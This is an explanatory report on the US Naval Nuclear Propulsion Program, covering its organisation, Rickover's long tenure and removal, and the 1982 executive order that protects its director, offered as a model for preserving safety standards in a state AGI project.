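# The US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program: how its safety regime outlasted administrations, and what a state AGI project could copy

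## What is the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program?

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program is the joint organization of the US Navy and the Department of Energy that builds and runs the reactors in American warships. It began in August 1948 as a small branch of the Navy's ship-design bureau under Captain Hyman Rickover, who led it for more than 33 years. The first nuclear-powered submarine, USS Nautilus, got under way on its reactor in 1955. Today every American submarine and aircraft carrier is nuclear-powered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

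The program is responsible for a reactor's whole life, from research and design through construction, testing, operation and repair to disposal. It also selects and trains the people who do the work. The program's official handbook (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025) traces these responsibilities to its charter, Executive Order 12344 of 1982, which Congress later wrote into law. One director, so far always an admiral, holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and answers for all of this work. The director's headquarters is called Naval Reactors, a name officials also use loosely for the whole program.

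### A reactor inside a ship

A reactor's core holds uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, a process called fission, the atom releases heat, more neutrons that can split other atoms, and fragments called fission products, many of them intensely radioactive. In a pressurized-water reactor, the type in all of today's American nuclear warships, pumps push water past the hot fuel and around a sealed loop of welded pipe, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The loop runs through steam generators, where heat passes through a metal wall into a second sealed loop, whose lower pressure lets the water boil. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propeller and another to make electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generators. The water in the two loops never mixes, so the radioactivity stays in the first. The reactor needs no air because nothing burns, and a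 submarine can make oxygen and fresh water from the sea, so the main limit on a patrol is how much food the crew can carry.

Engineers most fear losing the ability to cool the fuel. A shutdown stops the chain reaction almost at once, but the fission products keep producing heat long afterwards, and fuel that gets hot enough will melt and release them. On land, operators can bring in pumps, power and fire crews from outside, and people nearby can leave. A submarine crew under the Arctic ice can't get that help or leave, and it depends on the same reactor for air, water, heat and propulsion.

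In port, the danger extends to other people. The Navy bases a nuclear-powered carrier at Yokosuka, a Japanese city at the mouth of Tokyo Bay, and more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies voluntarily admit its nuclear ships. Navy policy is to keep radioactive releases as low as practicable, above all in harbors and within twelve miles of shore. The program publishes yearly measurements from the Japanese harbors, most recently in its *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026). A bad accident in one foreign harbor could well close many others to the Navy's nuclear ships, so even an admiral who cares only about warfighting has a reason to care about reactor safety.

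A Virginia-class submarine is only about 34 feet across, so the crew has to live close to the reactor. Designers place one shield around the reactor vessel and a second around the compartment that holds the vessel and its piping, and nobody enters that compartment until the reactor has shut down. The shielding works very well. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that the average nuclear-trained sailor's dose aboard ship in 2025 was less than three percent of what the average American gets from natural sources.

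A warship's reactor must also meet harder demands than a power station's. Its fuel has to survive shock loads more than ten times the earthquake loads that engineers assume for land-based reactors, according to *History of Naval Reactors*, an online history of the organization. The plant must change power quickly and often, make little noise, and run for years without refueling. The current director, Admiral William Houston, called the result an "incredibly complex and unforgiving technology" in testimony to the Senate (Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

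### The parts of the program

Engineers at headquarters in Washington make all the major technical decisions, from design and purchasing to maintenance and training, and write the standards everyone else follows. They also post representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to watch the work. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains its budget request to Congress, most of the department's federal staff in the program come from a pool of military engineers who have finished a five-year on-the-job training course that exists only at Naval Reactors.

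Two laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, New York, do the program's research and engineering and work only on naval reactors. The government owns them, and a contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates them along with two other sites. At the Kesselring Site in New York, engineers test new designs and sailors train on a prototype, which is a full propulsion plant on land. At the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho, technicians take apart spent fuel from the fleet and look for corrosion, wear and defects, so that designers can compare what happened inside a core with predictions made decades earlier. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) puts the combined staff of the four sites at more than 8,000.

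The hardware comes from private industry. Bechtel Plant Machinery, the program's purchasing contractor, buys the major components from other companies and checks their quality. A single heavy component can take four to eight years of forging, machining, welding and inspection. Two private shipyards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, build all the ships. Four public yards share the work of overhauling, refueling and retiring them. Between yard visits, bases and tenders (seagoing repair ships) help the crews.

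Every operator trains at the program's own schools. Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks studying subjects such as reactor physics and thermodynamics at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina. They then spend another 24 weeks learning to run a live reactor, either at the Kesselring prototype or aboard a retired submarine moored at Charleston as a training ship. They must qualify on a working plant before going to sea as operators, and again when they join a ship. The Navy designs its plants for crews with no scientists or engineers aboard, so it has to teach the sailors what they need to know. More than 158,000 people have qualified in the program's history.

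The fleet spans seven classes of ship, and some of those ships will serve for over half a century. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2025) gives this long service as a reason the program needs continuity of staff. For example, the program recently refueled two Los Angeles-class submarines. It had not refueled a boat of that class in nearly 15 years, and it needed people who knew how to install new cores that had been in storage for several decades.

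### How big it is

The latest official figures come from several documents with different dates, and they do not all agree.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 69 | End of 2025 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Aircraft carriers | 12 | End of 2025 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Reactor plants | 96 | Fiscal year 2027 request | Department of Energy |
| Operating experience | Over 7,600 reactor-years | December 2024 | Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program |
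| Energy Department funding | $2.134 billion | Fiscal year 2026 | Department of Energy |
| Energy Department funding requested | $2.394 billion | Fiscal year 2027 | Department of Energy |
| Federal posts on the Energy Department side | 246 | Fiscal year 2026 | Department of Energy |
| Laboratory staff | Over 8,000 | May 2026 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Shipyard employees | About 70,000 | December 2024 | Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program |

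A reactor-year is one reactor in operation for one year, the usual unit for counting experience with reactors.

In its budget request, the Department of Energy counted only 66 submarines and 11 carriers. The higher count most likely includes ships whose reactors already run but which the Navy has not yet accepted from the builder. The carrier John F. Kennedy was in that position in April 2026, when Houston said it would soon be delivered. The reactor total also fits this explanation. Each submarine has one reactor and each carrier has two, so 69 submarines, 12 carriers and the three research and training plants in the budget request add up to 96.

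The table shows only the Energy Department's share of the money, which pays mainly for research, laboratories and spent fuel. The Navy pays for the ships and their crews out of its own, much larger budget. The department requested a 12 percent increase for 2027, but spending on a new building in Idaho for handling spent fuel would rise by $268 million, more than the entire increase. The operating account, which includes research and development, would shrink by about 3 percent.

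The staffing figures show how thin the top layer is. In fiscal year 2025 an average of 230 federal employees on the Energy Department side, at headquarters and in the field office, oversaw laboratories with a staff some 35 times as large. (Naval Reactors also has staff on the Navy's books.)

### Safety culture

Safe operation also requires sailors to follow procedures at three in the morning, which good hardware and a small expert headquarters cannot ensure by themselves. That depends on what is usually called safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how much weight people give to safety when a deadline or an order conflicts with it. The term came out of the response to the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in a report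 on the accident that year. In 1991 the group defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that gets nuclear safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority.

The program is 38 years older than the phrase "safety culture", which was coined after Rickover had retired. Officials have since adopted it. Mueller and colleagues list a "robust safety culture" first among the program's achievements in protecting workers. They mean that workers and their line managers carry the main responsibility for safety, with specialists to assist and oversee them, and that staff look for near misses and fix the causes before anyone gets hurt. Almost any organization would claim a robust safety culture, so the label is weak evidence of one. The practices are better evidence because an outsider can check whether people follow them.

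### What a new administration changes

A US government department has a large permanent staff led by political appointees, whom a president's administration chooses and who usually leave with it. The government has roughly 4,000 posts for political appointees. In the Department of Energy, these posts include the secretary, the deputy secretary and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's semi-autonomous agency that looks after nuclear weapons and has housed Naval Reactors since 2000. The Navy's appointees include its secretary, under secretary and assistant secretaries.

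The secretary of the Navy can change between presidential elections. John Phelan took the job in March 2025, and by September 2026 President Trump was nominating Hung Cao for it, according to *Trump to nominate Hung Cao as Navy secretary* (Ceder, 2026).

New appointees bring new priorities, which show up in the president's annual budget request to Congress. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for 29 percent more for the NNSA as a whole, with new warheads a high priority, according to the overview volume of the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It also wanted to cut the American contribution to ITER, the international fusion experiment, in favor of fusion work at home. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, requested 8 percent less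 money and 7 percent fewer staff. Congress can refuse any of these requests, and often does, but the administration sets the direction.

Appointees can also reorganize the Navy. In 2026 it began moving about 70 percent of the functions and workforce of Naval Sea Systems Command, its engineering and shipbuilding arm, into new acquisition offices. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, the Navy has not yet made public how the change will affect Naval Reactors, which has had a place in that command since 1974.

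### The puzzle

Long federal programs tend to fare badly under these conditions. NASA's Constellation program, which was to return astronauts to the Moon, began under George W. Bush, and Barack Obama moved to cancel it. Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned burial site for the country's nuclear waste, won approval under Bush in 2002, and the Obama administration tried to withdraw it in 2010. Spent naval fuel was supposed to go there but is still stored in Idaho.

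The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program has had eight directors under fourteen presidents. Its civilian side has been part of four agencies in turn: the Atomic Energy Commission, the short-lived Energy Research and Development Administration, the Department of Energy proper and now the NNSA. The program maintains that its basic organization, responsibilities and technical discipline stayed intact through these moves.

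That is the program's account of itself, and it needs checking. One standard that is easy to trace is the limit on each worker's radiation dose, which the program set at 5 rem a year in 1967 (the rem is a unit of dose), when federal rules allowed more. The federal limit came down to 5 rem only in 1994, and the program's has stayed the same through every administration since Lyndon Johnson's. In 2022 the program dropped a separate limit of 3 rem per quarter. Mueller and colleagues explain that strict local controls had reduced the need for it, and that no one had received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. So the program does change its standards, but in this case at least the stated reason was technical.

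A government that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, would face the same problem of keeping standards in place. In a state AGI project, the government directs the development of AGI itself rather than only regulating companies or buying from them. In the United States, political appointees would oversee such a project, as they do other federal programs, and a new administration could loosen its safety rules unless something prevented it. Whether the naval program is a useful model depends on what kept its own rules in place, which may have been the charter, the admirals, or the fact that the people running the reactor sleep a few yards away from it.

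## How did Rickover keep control for over thirty years, and at what cost?

The charter dates only from 1982, and no law protected the leader's job during the program's first three decades. Hyman Rickover kept the job under eight presidents because he did not want to leave and had made himself very awkward to remove. Over many years, he had found support that his superiors in the Navy did not control.

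### Two offices for one man

Rickover ran the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships for most of the Second World War. In June 1946 the Navy sent him, four other officers and three civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to study whether nuclear energy could drive ships, according to NR-HA, a website on the program's history. That summer a new law put atomic energy under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Navy could not legally build a reactor on its own.

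The Commission had to make material for bombs, and the physicists who advised it wanted to compare several types of reactor before anyone built one for a submarine. Rickover thought physicists had too much say. At a meeting in October 1947, he asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the atomic bomb, whether he had waited for all the facts before building it. Oppenheimer answered that he did have all the facts, but conceded that nobody would have them all before building something as complicated as a power reactor.

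Rickover had little support in the Bureau of Ships either. Its chief, Admiral Earle Mills, worried that Rickover would move too fast, and split up the Oak Ridge group when it came back to Washington. Edward Beach, a submarine officer who helped Rickover in these years, recalled in his foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that Rickover's office was for a time a converted ladies' room, and that Rickover made sure everyone heard about it. The tiles had marks where the fixtures had been.

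Rickover had no authority of his own, so he drafted letters for people who did. In late 1947 he and a colleague drafted a letter from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Navy's top officer, to the secretary of the Navy, asking for a nuclear submarine by the mid-1950s. Beach and others on Nimitz's staff helped it get the necessary endorsements, which took weeks. Nimitz signed on December 5. The secretary signed three days later, along with several letters forwarding the request, which Rickover had also drafted. The Navy now had a formal requirement for a nuclear submarine, and the Bureau of Ships had instructions to work out with the Commission how to build it.

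Rickover's next draft, in January 1948, proposed a single office that would act for both agencies. The Commission refused. Its advisers wanted any Navy team to work under the Commission's control, and in March Mills accepted a compromise close to what they wanted. Rickover could not openly fight a deal his own chief had made, so he did nothing to carry it out. Weeks went by without progress, and Mills lost patience. On April 2, in front of 700 people, including most of the Commissioners, Mills gave an angry speech based on Rickover's draft. He complained that the country had done less than 1 percent of the work needed to design a nuclear submarine. The speech had little effect on the Commission, but it greatly affected Mills because he had now committed himself in public. In July he put Rickover in charge. He expected Rickover to insult people and embarrass the Navy, but had decided the job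 needed someone like that.

His branch of the Bureau of Ships opened that August. In February 1949 he also reported to the Commission's new reactor division, according to the chronology in the U.S. Naval Academy's *Hyman G. Rickover Papers, 1916-2000* (2023). The defense think tank CSBA calls this a "loyal coup" and credits the Navy's new branch with forcing the Commission to create a matching division. That probably gives him too much credit, because the Commission was already reorganizing for its own reasons.

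Rickover was only a branch chief in each agency, with several layers of officials above him, but holding both posts gave him more influence than either would have alone. He had access to both organizations, so it was almost impossible for either to act without his knowledge, and he could represent each in its dealings with the other. If neither agency was acting, he could write a letter asking the Navy to act, for the head of the Commission's reactor division to sign, and then write the Navy's approval for Mills to sign. Both men still had to agree to sign, which often took weeks of persuasion, but a refusal by one agency was no longer final.

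He dealt with contractors in much the same way. Before a decisive meeting with the Commission in August 1948, he got Westinghouse to promise a separate nuclear department and a team of engineers for training, then used those promises to persuade the Commission that industry was ready. When Westinghouse later offered fewer engineers than it had promised, Rickover pointed out that he had already relied on its word to win over the Commission, and the company agreed that it could not back out. It signed a contract that December to build the land prototype of the plant for Nautilus.

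### The promotion fight of 1953

The Navy could still get rid of him by leaving him a captain. Boards of admirals met in secret each year to choose which captains to promote. They gave no reasons, and captains normally could not appeal. A captain rejected twice was expected to retire. A board passed over Rickover in July 1951. In the summer of 1952 the secretary of the Navy gave him a medal for "the most important piece of development work in the history of the Navy", and the next day another board met and rejected him again, as Time's *Science* section reported. He would have to leave on June 30, 1953, before Nautilus was finished.

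Many officers disliked him, and Beach thought anti-Semitism played a part in some of the slights, though other Jewish officers of the time were popular. There was also a respectable argument against promoting him. The Navy rotated its officers every few years to give them broad experience and to avoid depending on any one specialist. Under that system, authority belonged to the post, and any qualified officer could fill it. The chief of the Bureau of Ships told Congress in March 1953 that several other engineering captains were well qualified to run the nuclear project. Rickover thought this was absurd. In his office, authority went to whoever knew the most about the work, and no one knew as much as he did.

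The bureau chief suggested that Rickover retire and let the Navy call him back to the same job. Rickover refused because he thought a captain whom the Navy had rejected would have too little influence over the shipyards and the fleet. His staff instead fed material to the press and to friendly members of Congress. One was Sidney Yates, who represented the Chicago district from which Rickover had entered the Naval Academy. JTA's *U.S. Navy's Refusal to Promote Jewish Captain Criticized* reports that Yates called the Navy's decision a shocking example of waste. Yates also introduced a bill to put civilians on the selection boards. Another was Senator Henry Jackson, who had got to know Rickover a few months earlier during a long wait for a nuclear test in the Pacific.

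The Senate had leverage because it confirms military promotions. On February 26, 1953, its Armed Services Committee announced that it was holding up the promotions of 39 captains to rear admiral while it looked into the selection system. The delay threatened the careers of men who had nothing to do with the dispute, and the Navy soon gave way. Secretary Robert Anderson arranged for a board to keep some engineering captains on for another year, with an instruction that at least one must have experience in atomic propulsion for ships. The next promotion board would have the same instruction.

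While the captains waited, the prototype of the Nautilus plant reached full power in the Idaho desert. Rickover's engineers planned a 24-hour run in late June, but he ordered 100 hours. After about 60 hours, a coolant pump began making strange noises, instruments became erratic, and the staff asked to shut down. Rickover, who was in Washington, refused and took responsibility for the result. He had judged that the reactor was safe and that the engineers were really worried about damaging the steam machinery. By the end of the run, the crew had plotted an imaginary voyage as far as Ireland.

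The board met in July. Its engineering members still would not vote for Rickover, but the officers from the seagoing branches outvoted them and made him a rear admiral. Beach wrote that this was the only time outside pressure overturned a forced retirement of this kind. The promotion gave Rickover some independence from the Navy and caused much hostility toward him within it. From then on, his position depended mainly on Congress.

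### How support in Congress worked

Rickover became a vice admiral in 1958 and a full admiral in 1973. He reached his next retirement deadline in January 1964, when he turned 64. The Navy retired him and immediately returned him to active duty. After that he served two-year terms, which the Johnson, Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations renewed every time. This gave him very little legal protection, because any of those administrations could have removed him by letting a term run out. All of them decided that removing him was not worth a fight in Congress.

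Part of Rickover's support came from results. Nautilus worked, and in 1958 it became the first ship to reach the North Pole. Between 1959 and 1961 Congress authorized 24 more nuclear submarines. Members who had backed Rickover in 1953 could see what their support had produced, and very few sponsors of military research projects can do that.

Military officers normally defend their service's position before Congress. Rickover also spoke for himself, and he attacked other admirals and Navy programs in front of the committees that funded them. Schratz (1983), in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, thought Rickover was one of the few people in Washington who understood that members of Congress would rather give money to a person than to an institution. The hearing records show how much time they gave him. In the U.S. Senate's *Fiscal Year 1982 Department of Energy Authorization for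 National Security Programs* (1981), his section runs for about 200 pages, compared with eight for the next witness, the president of Sandia National Laboratories. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971* (1970) and *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1977* each have a whole volume for his testimony. Another committee's selection, *1982 Significant Rickover Testimony and Speeches*, runs for 773 pages even though it leaves out his known appearances before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the body that mattered most to the program.

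Rickover courted members of Congress, as James Fallows described in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. On trial cruises he wrote members of the important committees letters postmarked from the North Atlantic, and he eventually installed a typewriter with a memory to write them faster. He also gave them bottles of water from the North Pole. The Navy had usually named attack submarines after fish, but Rickover began naming some after congressmen who had sat on the committees he needed. His flattery passed for plain speaking because he mixed it with so many sharp remarks about everybody else. Fallows compared him with J. Edgar Hoover, who kept his job at the FBI for decades partly because politicians feared his files. Rickover instead made politicians want to be on his side.

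Those remarks made good newspaper copy, and the press generally told the story as one man against a stupid bureaucracy. Rickover encouraged this, telling one committee that the Navy had opposed nuclear power from the beginning. Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, who published a biography of him in 1982, looked for opposition to nuclear submarines and could not find any. The events of 1947 and 1948 largely support them. No senior officer was really against the idea, but very few thought it was urgent. The exaggeration still helped Rickover, because a congressman who believed the Navy would neglect nuclear power without him had to protect him to protect the submarines.

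### What critics say it cost

Much of the published criticism goes back to Polmar and Allen's biography. Fallows and Schratz were both reviewing it, so the three should not count as separate sources. Rickover was hostile to the book, and Polmar and Allen relied heavily on interviews with people who either worshipped him or hated him. Beach admired Rickover and still confirmed several of the worst charges, which makes his account a useful check.

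The best-known complaint is about the interviews. Rickover interviewed every officer who applied to the nuclear program, thousands in all. He swore at candidates, humiliated them and sent some to sit in a broom closet. He rejected one after learning that the young man's father was an enemy of his. A former head of Navy personnel said that young officers told him after their interviews that they did not want to stay in a Navy with such an admiral.

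Rickover's defenders say the interviews tested whether candidates could keep thinking under stress, as people who run reactors must. The Nuclear Museum counts the interviews among his strict standards and gives him most of the credit for the Navy's lack of reactor accidents. Beach thought the interviews' purpose was to show who was in charge. Rickover's staff had already screened the candidates, the conversations hardly ever touched on engineering, and Beach thought the people Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. Rickover's successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, kept the interviews and told the Naval Historical Foundation (2000) that his were just as tough but not as harsh. This suggests the program could select officers carefully without abusing them.

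Many officers outside the program thought it was damaging the rest of the Navy. Elmo Zumwalt, the Navy's top officer in the early 1970s, said that the service had two enemies, the Soviet Union first and Rickover second. The program took many of the best young officers, and its sailors had higher pay. Schratz, a retired submarine captain, complained that nuclear sailors rarely helped to load stores and never worked in the mess, so a petty officer from the front of the boat might have to serve dinner to a more junior man from the engine room. Nuclear officers also got little time ashore, with only 122 of their 1,500 posts on land by Schratz's count. Many of them left. In 1980 the Navy had to draft Naval Academy graduates into nuclear service, which had always been voluntary, and in 1981 only about a third of nuclear submarine officers stayed on, the worst rate for any group of naval officers.

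Rickover's defenders reply that the rest of the Navy needed higher standards. One of his own commanding officers asked where else in American life anyone could still find excellence, and even Schratz considered Rickover's insistence on it his greatest contribution. McKee noted that tight budgets in the late 1970s left many ships and aircraft in poor condition, but submarines held up better. He thought this was probably because Rickover insisted on good upkeep in the propulsion plant and the habit spread to the rest of the boat. Both sides could be right, because the program demanded more of its people than the wider Navy did, which kept the machinery in good order but also wore the people out.

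Critics also say that Rickover, having led one technical revolution, blocked the next. The Navy's second nuclear submarine, the first Seawolf, used liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat from the reactor, which promised a smaller plant. The system gave trouble because the metals of the time were not good enough, and Rickover abandoned sodium cooling permanently. Schratz accuses him of ending research into lighter reactors elsewhere in the Navy as well, and quotes the Seawolf's first captain, Richard Laning, who suggested giving a successful revolutionary five years and then shooting him. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built the Alfa, a submarine that was smaller, faster and deeper-diving than anything in the American fleet.

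American submarines kept getting larger and more expensive. By 1982 a Los Angeles-class boat cost over $600 million, and the Navy could afford only two or three a year. Schratz says Rickover's wish for a new reactor helped determine the size of the Trident missile, since missiles that fit into a stretched version of the existing submarine would not have needed a new propulsion plant. A government commission's 1975 case study gives this claim some support, as it found that strategic need was a secondary reason for the design.

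The case for Rickover's caution is that a warship has different needs from a laboratory. From 1948 his group wanted simple plants that would run reliably for long periods, with parts that sailors could reach to repair. Water-cooled reactors met these needs and sodium-cooled ones had not, so staying with water was a defensible engineering choice. On the size of the fleet, Rickover asked Congress in his last testimony, "What is the difference whether we have 100 nuclear submarines or 200?" He thought either fleet could sink everything on the oceans. But McKee, who was not hostile to the program, gave an account that supports the critics. He said that when he took over, Naval Reactors had not designed a new propulsion plant for attack submarines since 1964, and the Soviets were catching up. That long gap is much harder to defend than the choice of water.

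The charge that matters most for the program's survival is that Rickover drove out anyone who might replace him. Admiral Ralph James, his chief at the Bureau of Ships for four years, said that officers who began to challenge Rickover were soon transferred out, and that at least four of them could have done the job as well or better. Schratz lists seven officers from the early program whom he considered brilliant. Most were Schratz's classmates at the Naval Academy, which may have biased him. But Beach, who was one of the seven, made the same accusation in his own foreword, writing that Rickover wanted no heir and got rid of each potential one as soon as he could identify him.

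Rickover defended his long tenure by arguing that it makes an official responsible. Someone who holds a job for two years can blame his predecessor when something goes wrong, and Rickover told Congress that he could never do that. The argument has considerable merit, although Fallows points out that Rickover did not always live up to it. On the evening the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, he telephoned the Bureau of Ships to say that he was responsible only for the submarine's propulsion plant. The argument also justifies only keeping a competent person for a long time, not leaving the Navy without a replacement when that person is 81.

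### The removal

By 1981 Rickover had also spent years fighting the companies that built his ships. Electric Boat and Newport News had filed very large claims against the Navy for costs above the contract price. According to McKee, a yard would work on a ship until it was nearly ready, then submit a claim for the overrun and refuse to deliver until the Navy paid. Rickover called the claims fraudulent, while McKee, more cautiously, called them "at least spurious". The Navy was in a weak position because it had no other yards to turn to. GAO (1983), a report on the shipbuilding industry, cited Rickover's view that the Navy had no alternative but to carry on, despite a decade of large claims and other problems.

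McKee had no doubt that the companies had lobbied one administration after another to do something about Rickover. Rickover's removal under Ronald Reagan does not look like a favor to Electric Boat, however, because the new administration was fighting with that company too. According to the opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing on the yard, a Navy admiral had made the company look "totally inept", and the secretaries of defense and the Navy had been publicly hostile as well. Those two secretaries, Caspar Weinberger and John Lehman, were both involved in removing Rickover, though they may have wanted the quarrel over claims to end.

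His age was a more obvious reason. Accounts of the removal often point to the sea trials of the submarine La Jolla in July 1981. Rickover was directing a test in which the boat goes from full speed ahead to full astern, and the crew reportedly lost control of its depth for a time. Lehman is said to have taken this as proof that the admiral was no longer fit for the work. But a sailor who stood watch on the San Francisco's trials that year wrote in theleansubmariner's *Sea Trials* (2019) that Rickover looked old and frail but didn't act it during the two days. One bad test would not settle whether he was still fit, but he was 81 and still insisted on running such tests in person, a risk the Navy had long tolerated.

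Lehman, who was 39, recommended that Rickover retire a few days before the Navy commissioned its first Trident submarine, according to Time's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor*. On November 9, 1981, Rickover learned from a White House leak that he would not get another term. The Pentagon had confirmed the decision by November 18, when a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, reported it in *Admiral retired* (1981). The administration could remove him without firing him, by letting his appointment lapse on January 31, 1982. Any administration since 1964 could have done the same.

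It is still unclear who decided to replace Rickover. McKee said the main people involved were Lehman, Weinberger and Admiral James Watkins, who commanded the Pacific Fleet and was about to become the Navy's top officer. Lehman later wrote that he had made the decision himself. Weinberger, as far as McKee knew, never said who had. In December, Watkins telephoned McKee and told him to plan to take over. Rickover's former deputy, William Wegner, had left the government several years before, but he knew how to handle Rickover and quietly helped with the transition. The secretary of energy also had to agree, because the director worked for his department too. By unwritten custom, neither secretary could dismiss a director without the other's agreement.

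Lehman suggested that McKee spend six months as Rickover's deputy to learn the job. McKee refused, saying that many organizations had named a successor who never took over, and that he knew Rickover well enough to expect the same. He wanted to take over as quickly as possible, and Lehman agreed. McKee was a submarine commander who knew Naval Reactors from a tour there, but he was not one of its senior engineers.

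The great fear was that those engineers would resign in protest. Most had served well past the minimum, for much less money than industry would have paid them, largely out of loyalty to Rickover. One section head stayed even though a British firm offered him over $300,000 a year. By McKee's account, the organization as a whole stayed too, because its senior people soon saw that McKee would leave the basic principles alone. The best answer to the complaint about successors is that Rickover had trained a staff that could work for somebody else, even though he had not trained an heir. McKee did not want to rely on custom as Rickover had, and he got Reagan to sign the charter just before taking over.

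A retired associate of Rickover's also proposed to the secretary of energy that a group of advisers, with the associate as chairman, oversee the work of McKee, the new director. The secretary had no technical background and wanted some way to be confident in the program. McKee told him that if he had no confidence in the director he should find another one, and nothing came of the idea. McKee had to offer to give up his job to stop a proposal that Rickover could have defeated with a few calls to Congress.

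Congress did not rescue Rickover this time. It had abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, his strongest base of support, in 1977, and it was harder to argue for keeping a man in his eighties than for promoting one of 53. Many members of Congress came to Rickover's retirement dinner, according to Vice Admiral Nils Thunman, who told the Pritzker Military Museum & Library that he and Watkins were the only naval officers there. But when Rickover gave his farewell testimony on January 28, 1982, Schratz counted only three members in the room.

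Rickover used the occasion to attack large corporations, as Multinational Monitor's *U.S. Military Contractors Assailed by Admiral Rickover in Parting Speech* (1982) recorded. He complained that executives took the profits from their subsidiaries while avoiding responsibility for the contracts. The committee's published record of the hearing, which begins with *Rickover Final Thorough Testimony* (1982), includes a separate part on the shipbuilding claims. He also said that the United States and the Soviet Union had more than enough nuclear weapons, and he offered to take charge of disarmament. Fallows wondered why Rickover had kept this opinion to himself during the thirty years he was asking for more submarines.

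### The gifts from General Dynamics

In 1985 it came out that Rickover had accepted gifts from General Dynamics, the owner of Electric Boat, for about 16 years. The gifts included jewelry and were worth roughly $67,000. Lehman, who was still secretary of the Navy, sent him a letter of censure that May.

Rickover, who died in July 1986, replied that his conscience was clear and that no gift had ever influenced his decisions. This is easy to believe, since he had fought Electric Boat's claims harder than anyone else in the government. But rules against gifts exist so that the public does not have to rely on an official's own opinion of his honesty. Rickover had enforced rules on everyone else for three decades without accepting such excuses, and no one in the program could enforce the gift rules on him.

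## What legal powers and protections does the director have?

When Kinnaird McKee agreed to replace Rickover, hardly anything about the job was written down. McKee told the Naval Historical Foundation that the rules "had just evolved", and that the only organization chart of Naval Reactors he knew of was in Chinese. He lacked Rickover's friends in Congress, so before taking over he helped write down how the program already worked. President Reagan signed the result as Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982. Most of the director's protections today come from its ten short sections.

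### The ten sections

The order's stated purpose is to preserve the "basic structure, policies, and practices" that the program had already developed (Reagan Library, 1982). Section 1 describes a single program with two units, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Navy. Section 2 requires the same person to head both, so neither department can have its own director. Before the order, either could have ended Rickover's joint authority by giving its post to somebody else.

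Section 2 also requires the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. That would rule out a campaign donor or an executive from another industry. But the order doesn't set a minimum amount of experience or assign anyone to check it. The director can be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired.

Under section 3 of the order, the secretary of energy and the secretary of the Navy each appoint the director for their own department, with the president's approval (which the Navy secretary must seek through the secretary of defense). The term is eight years, but the two secretaries can end it early or extend it if they both agree. McKee remembered the old custom as an understanding between the secretaries of energy and defense, whereas the order gives the decision to the secretaries of energy and the Navy.

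An administration could drop Rickover just by letting a two-year term run out. Under the charter, a director stays for eight years unless two secretaries in different departments both decide otherwise, so anyone who serves the full term will be in office for two presidential elections. After eight years, either secretary can block an extension by withholding agreement. McKee, the first director under these rules, left a little early, after seven years at Naval Reactors according to the introduction to his interviews (complete transcript online, Naval Historical Foundation, 2022).

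When an officer becomes director, Section 4 requires the executive branch to nominate them for four-star admiral, the same rank as the commanders of the fleets. The Senate must confirm that rank. A civilian director's salary would be set at appointment, and the order doesn't require the Senate to confirm a civilian.

Sections 5 and 7 list the director's responsibilities in the two departments in nearly identical words. Both lists run from research and development through design, purchasing, construction, testing, overhaul, refueling, operating procedures and maintenance to the final disposal of the plant. One office is therefore responsible for a reactor throughout its life, and its designers can't leave the used core for another office to deal with. At the Department of Energy, the director directly supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, the prototypes and the facility in Idaho that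 examines spent fuel.

Sections 5(c) and 8(a) give the director the safety powers, again in almost identical words. The director is responsible for reactor safety and radiation control, and can set and enforce standards covering the environment and the health of workers, operators and the general public. A shipyard manager who is refused an exception by the Department of Energy can't get it from the Navy instead, because the same person is responsible for safety in both.

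The director must also agree to the selection, training, qualification and assignment of anyone who supervises, operates or maintains a naval propulsion plant for the government. This includes many people outside the director's own staff, so the Navy's personnel office can't send an engineer officer to a submarine if the director objects.

Sections 6 and 9 of the order cover reporting. In the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's top officer. In the Department of Energy, the director originally reported to the secretary through the assistant secretary for nuclear energy. The director also has direct access to both secretaries, and so can bypass a superior who isn't acting on a problem. The same access extends to everyone who operates or maintains a plant, so the director can question a sailor in an engine room without first asking the sailor's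 captain. The order contains nothing about access to Congress, which gave Rickover most of his power.

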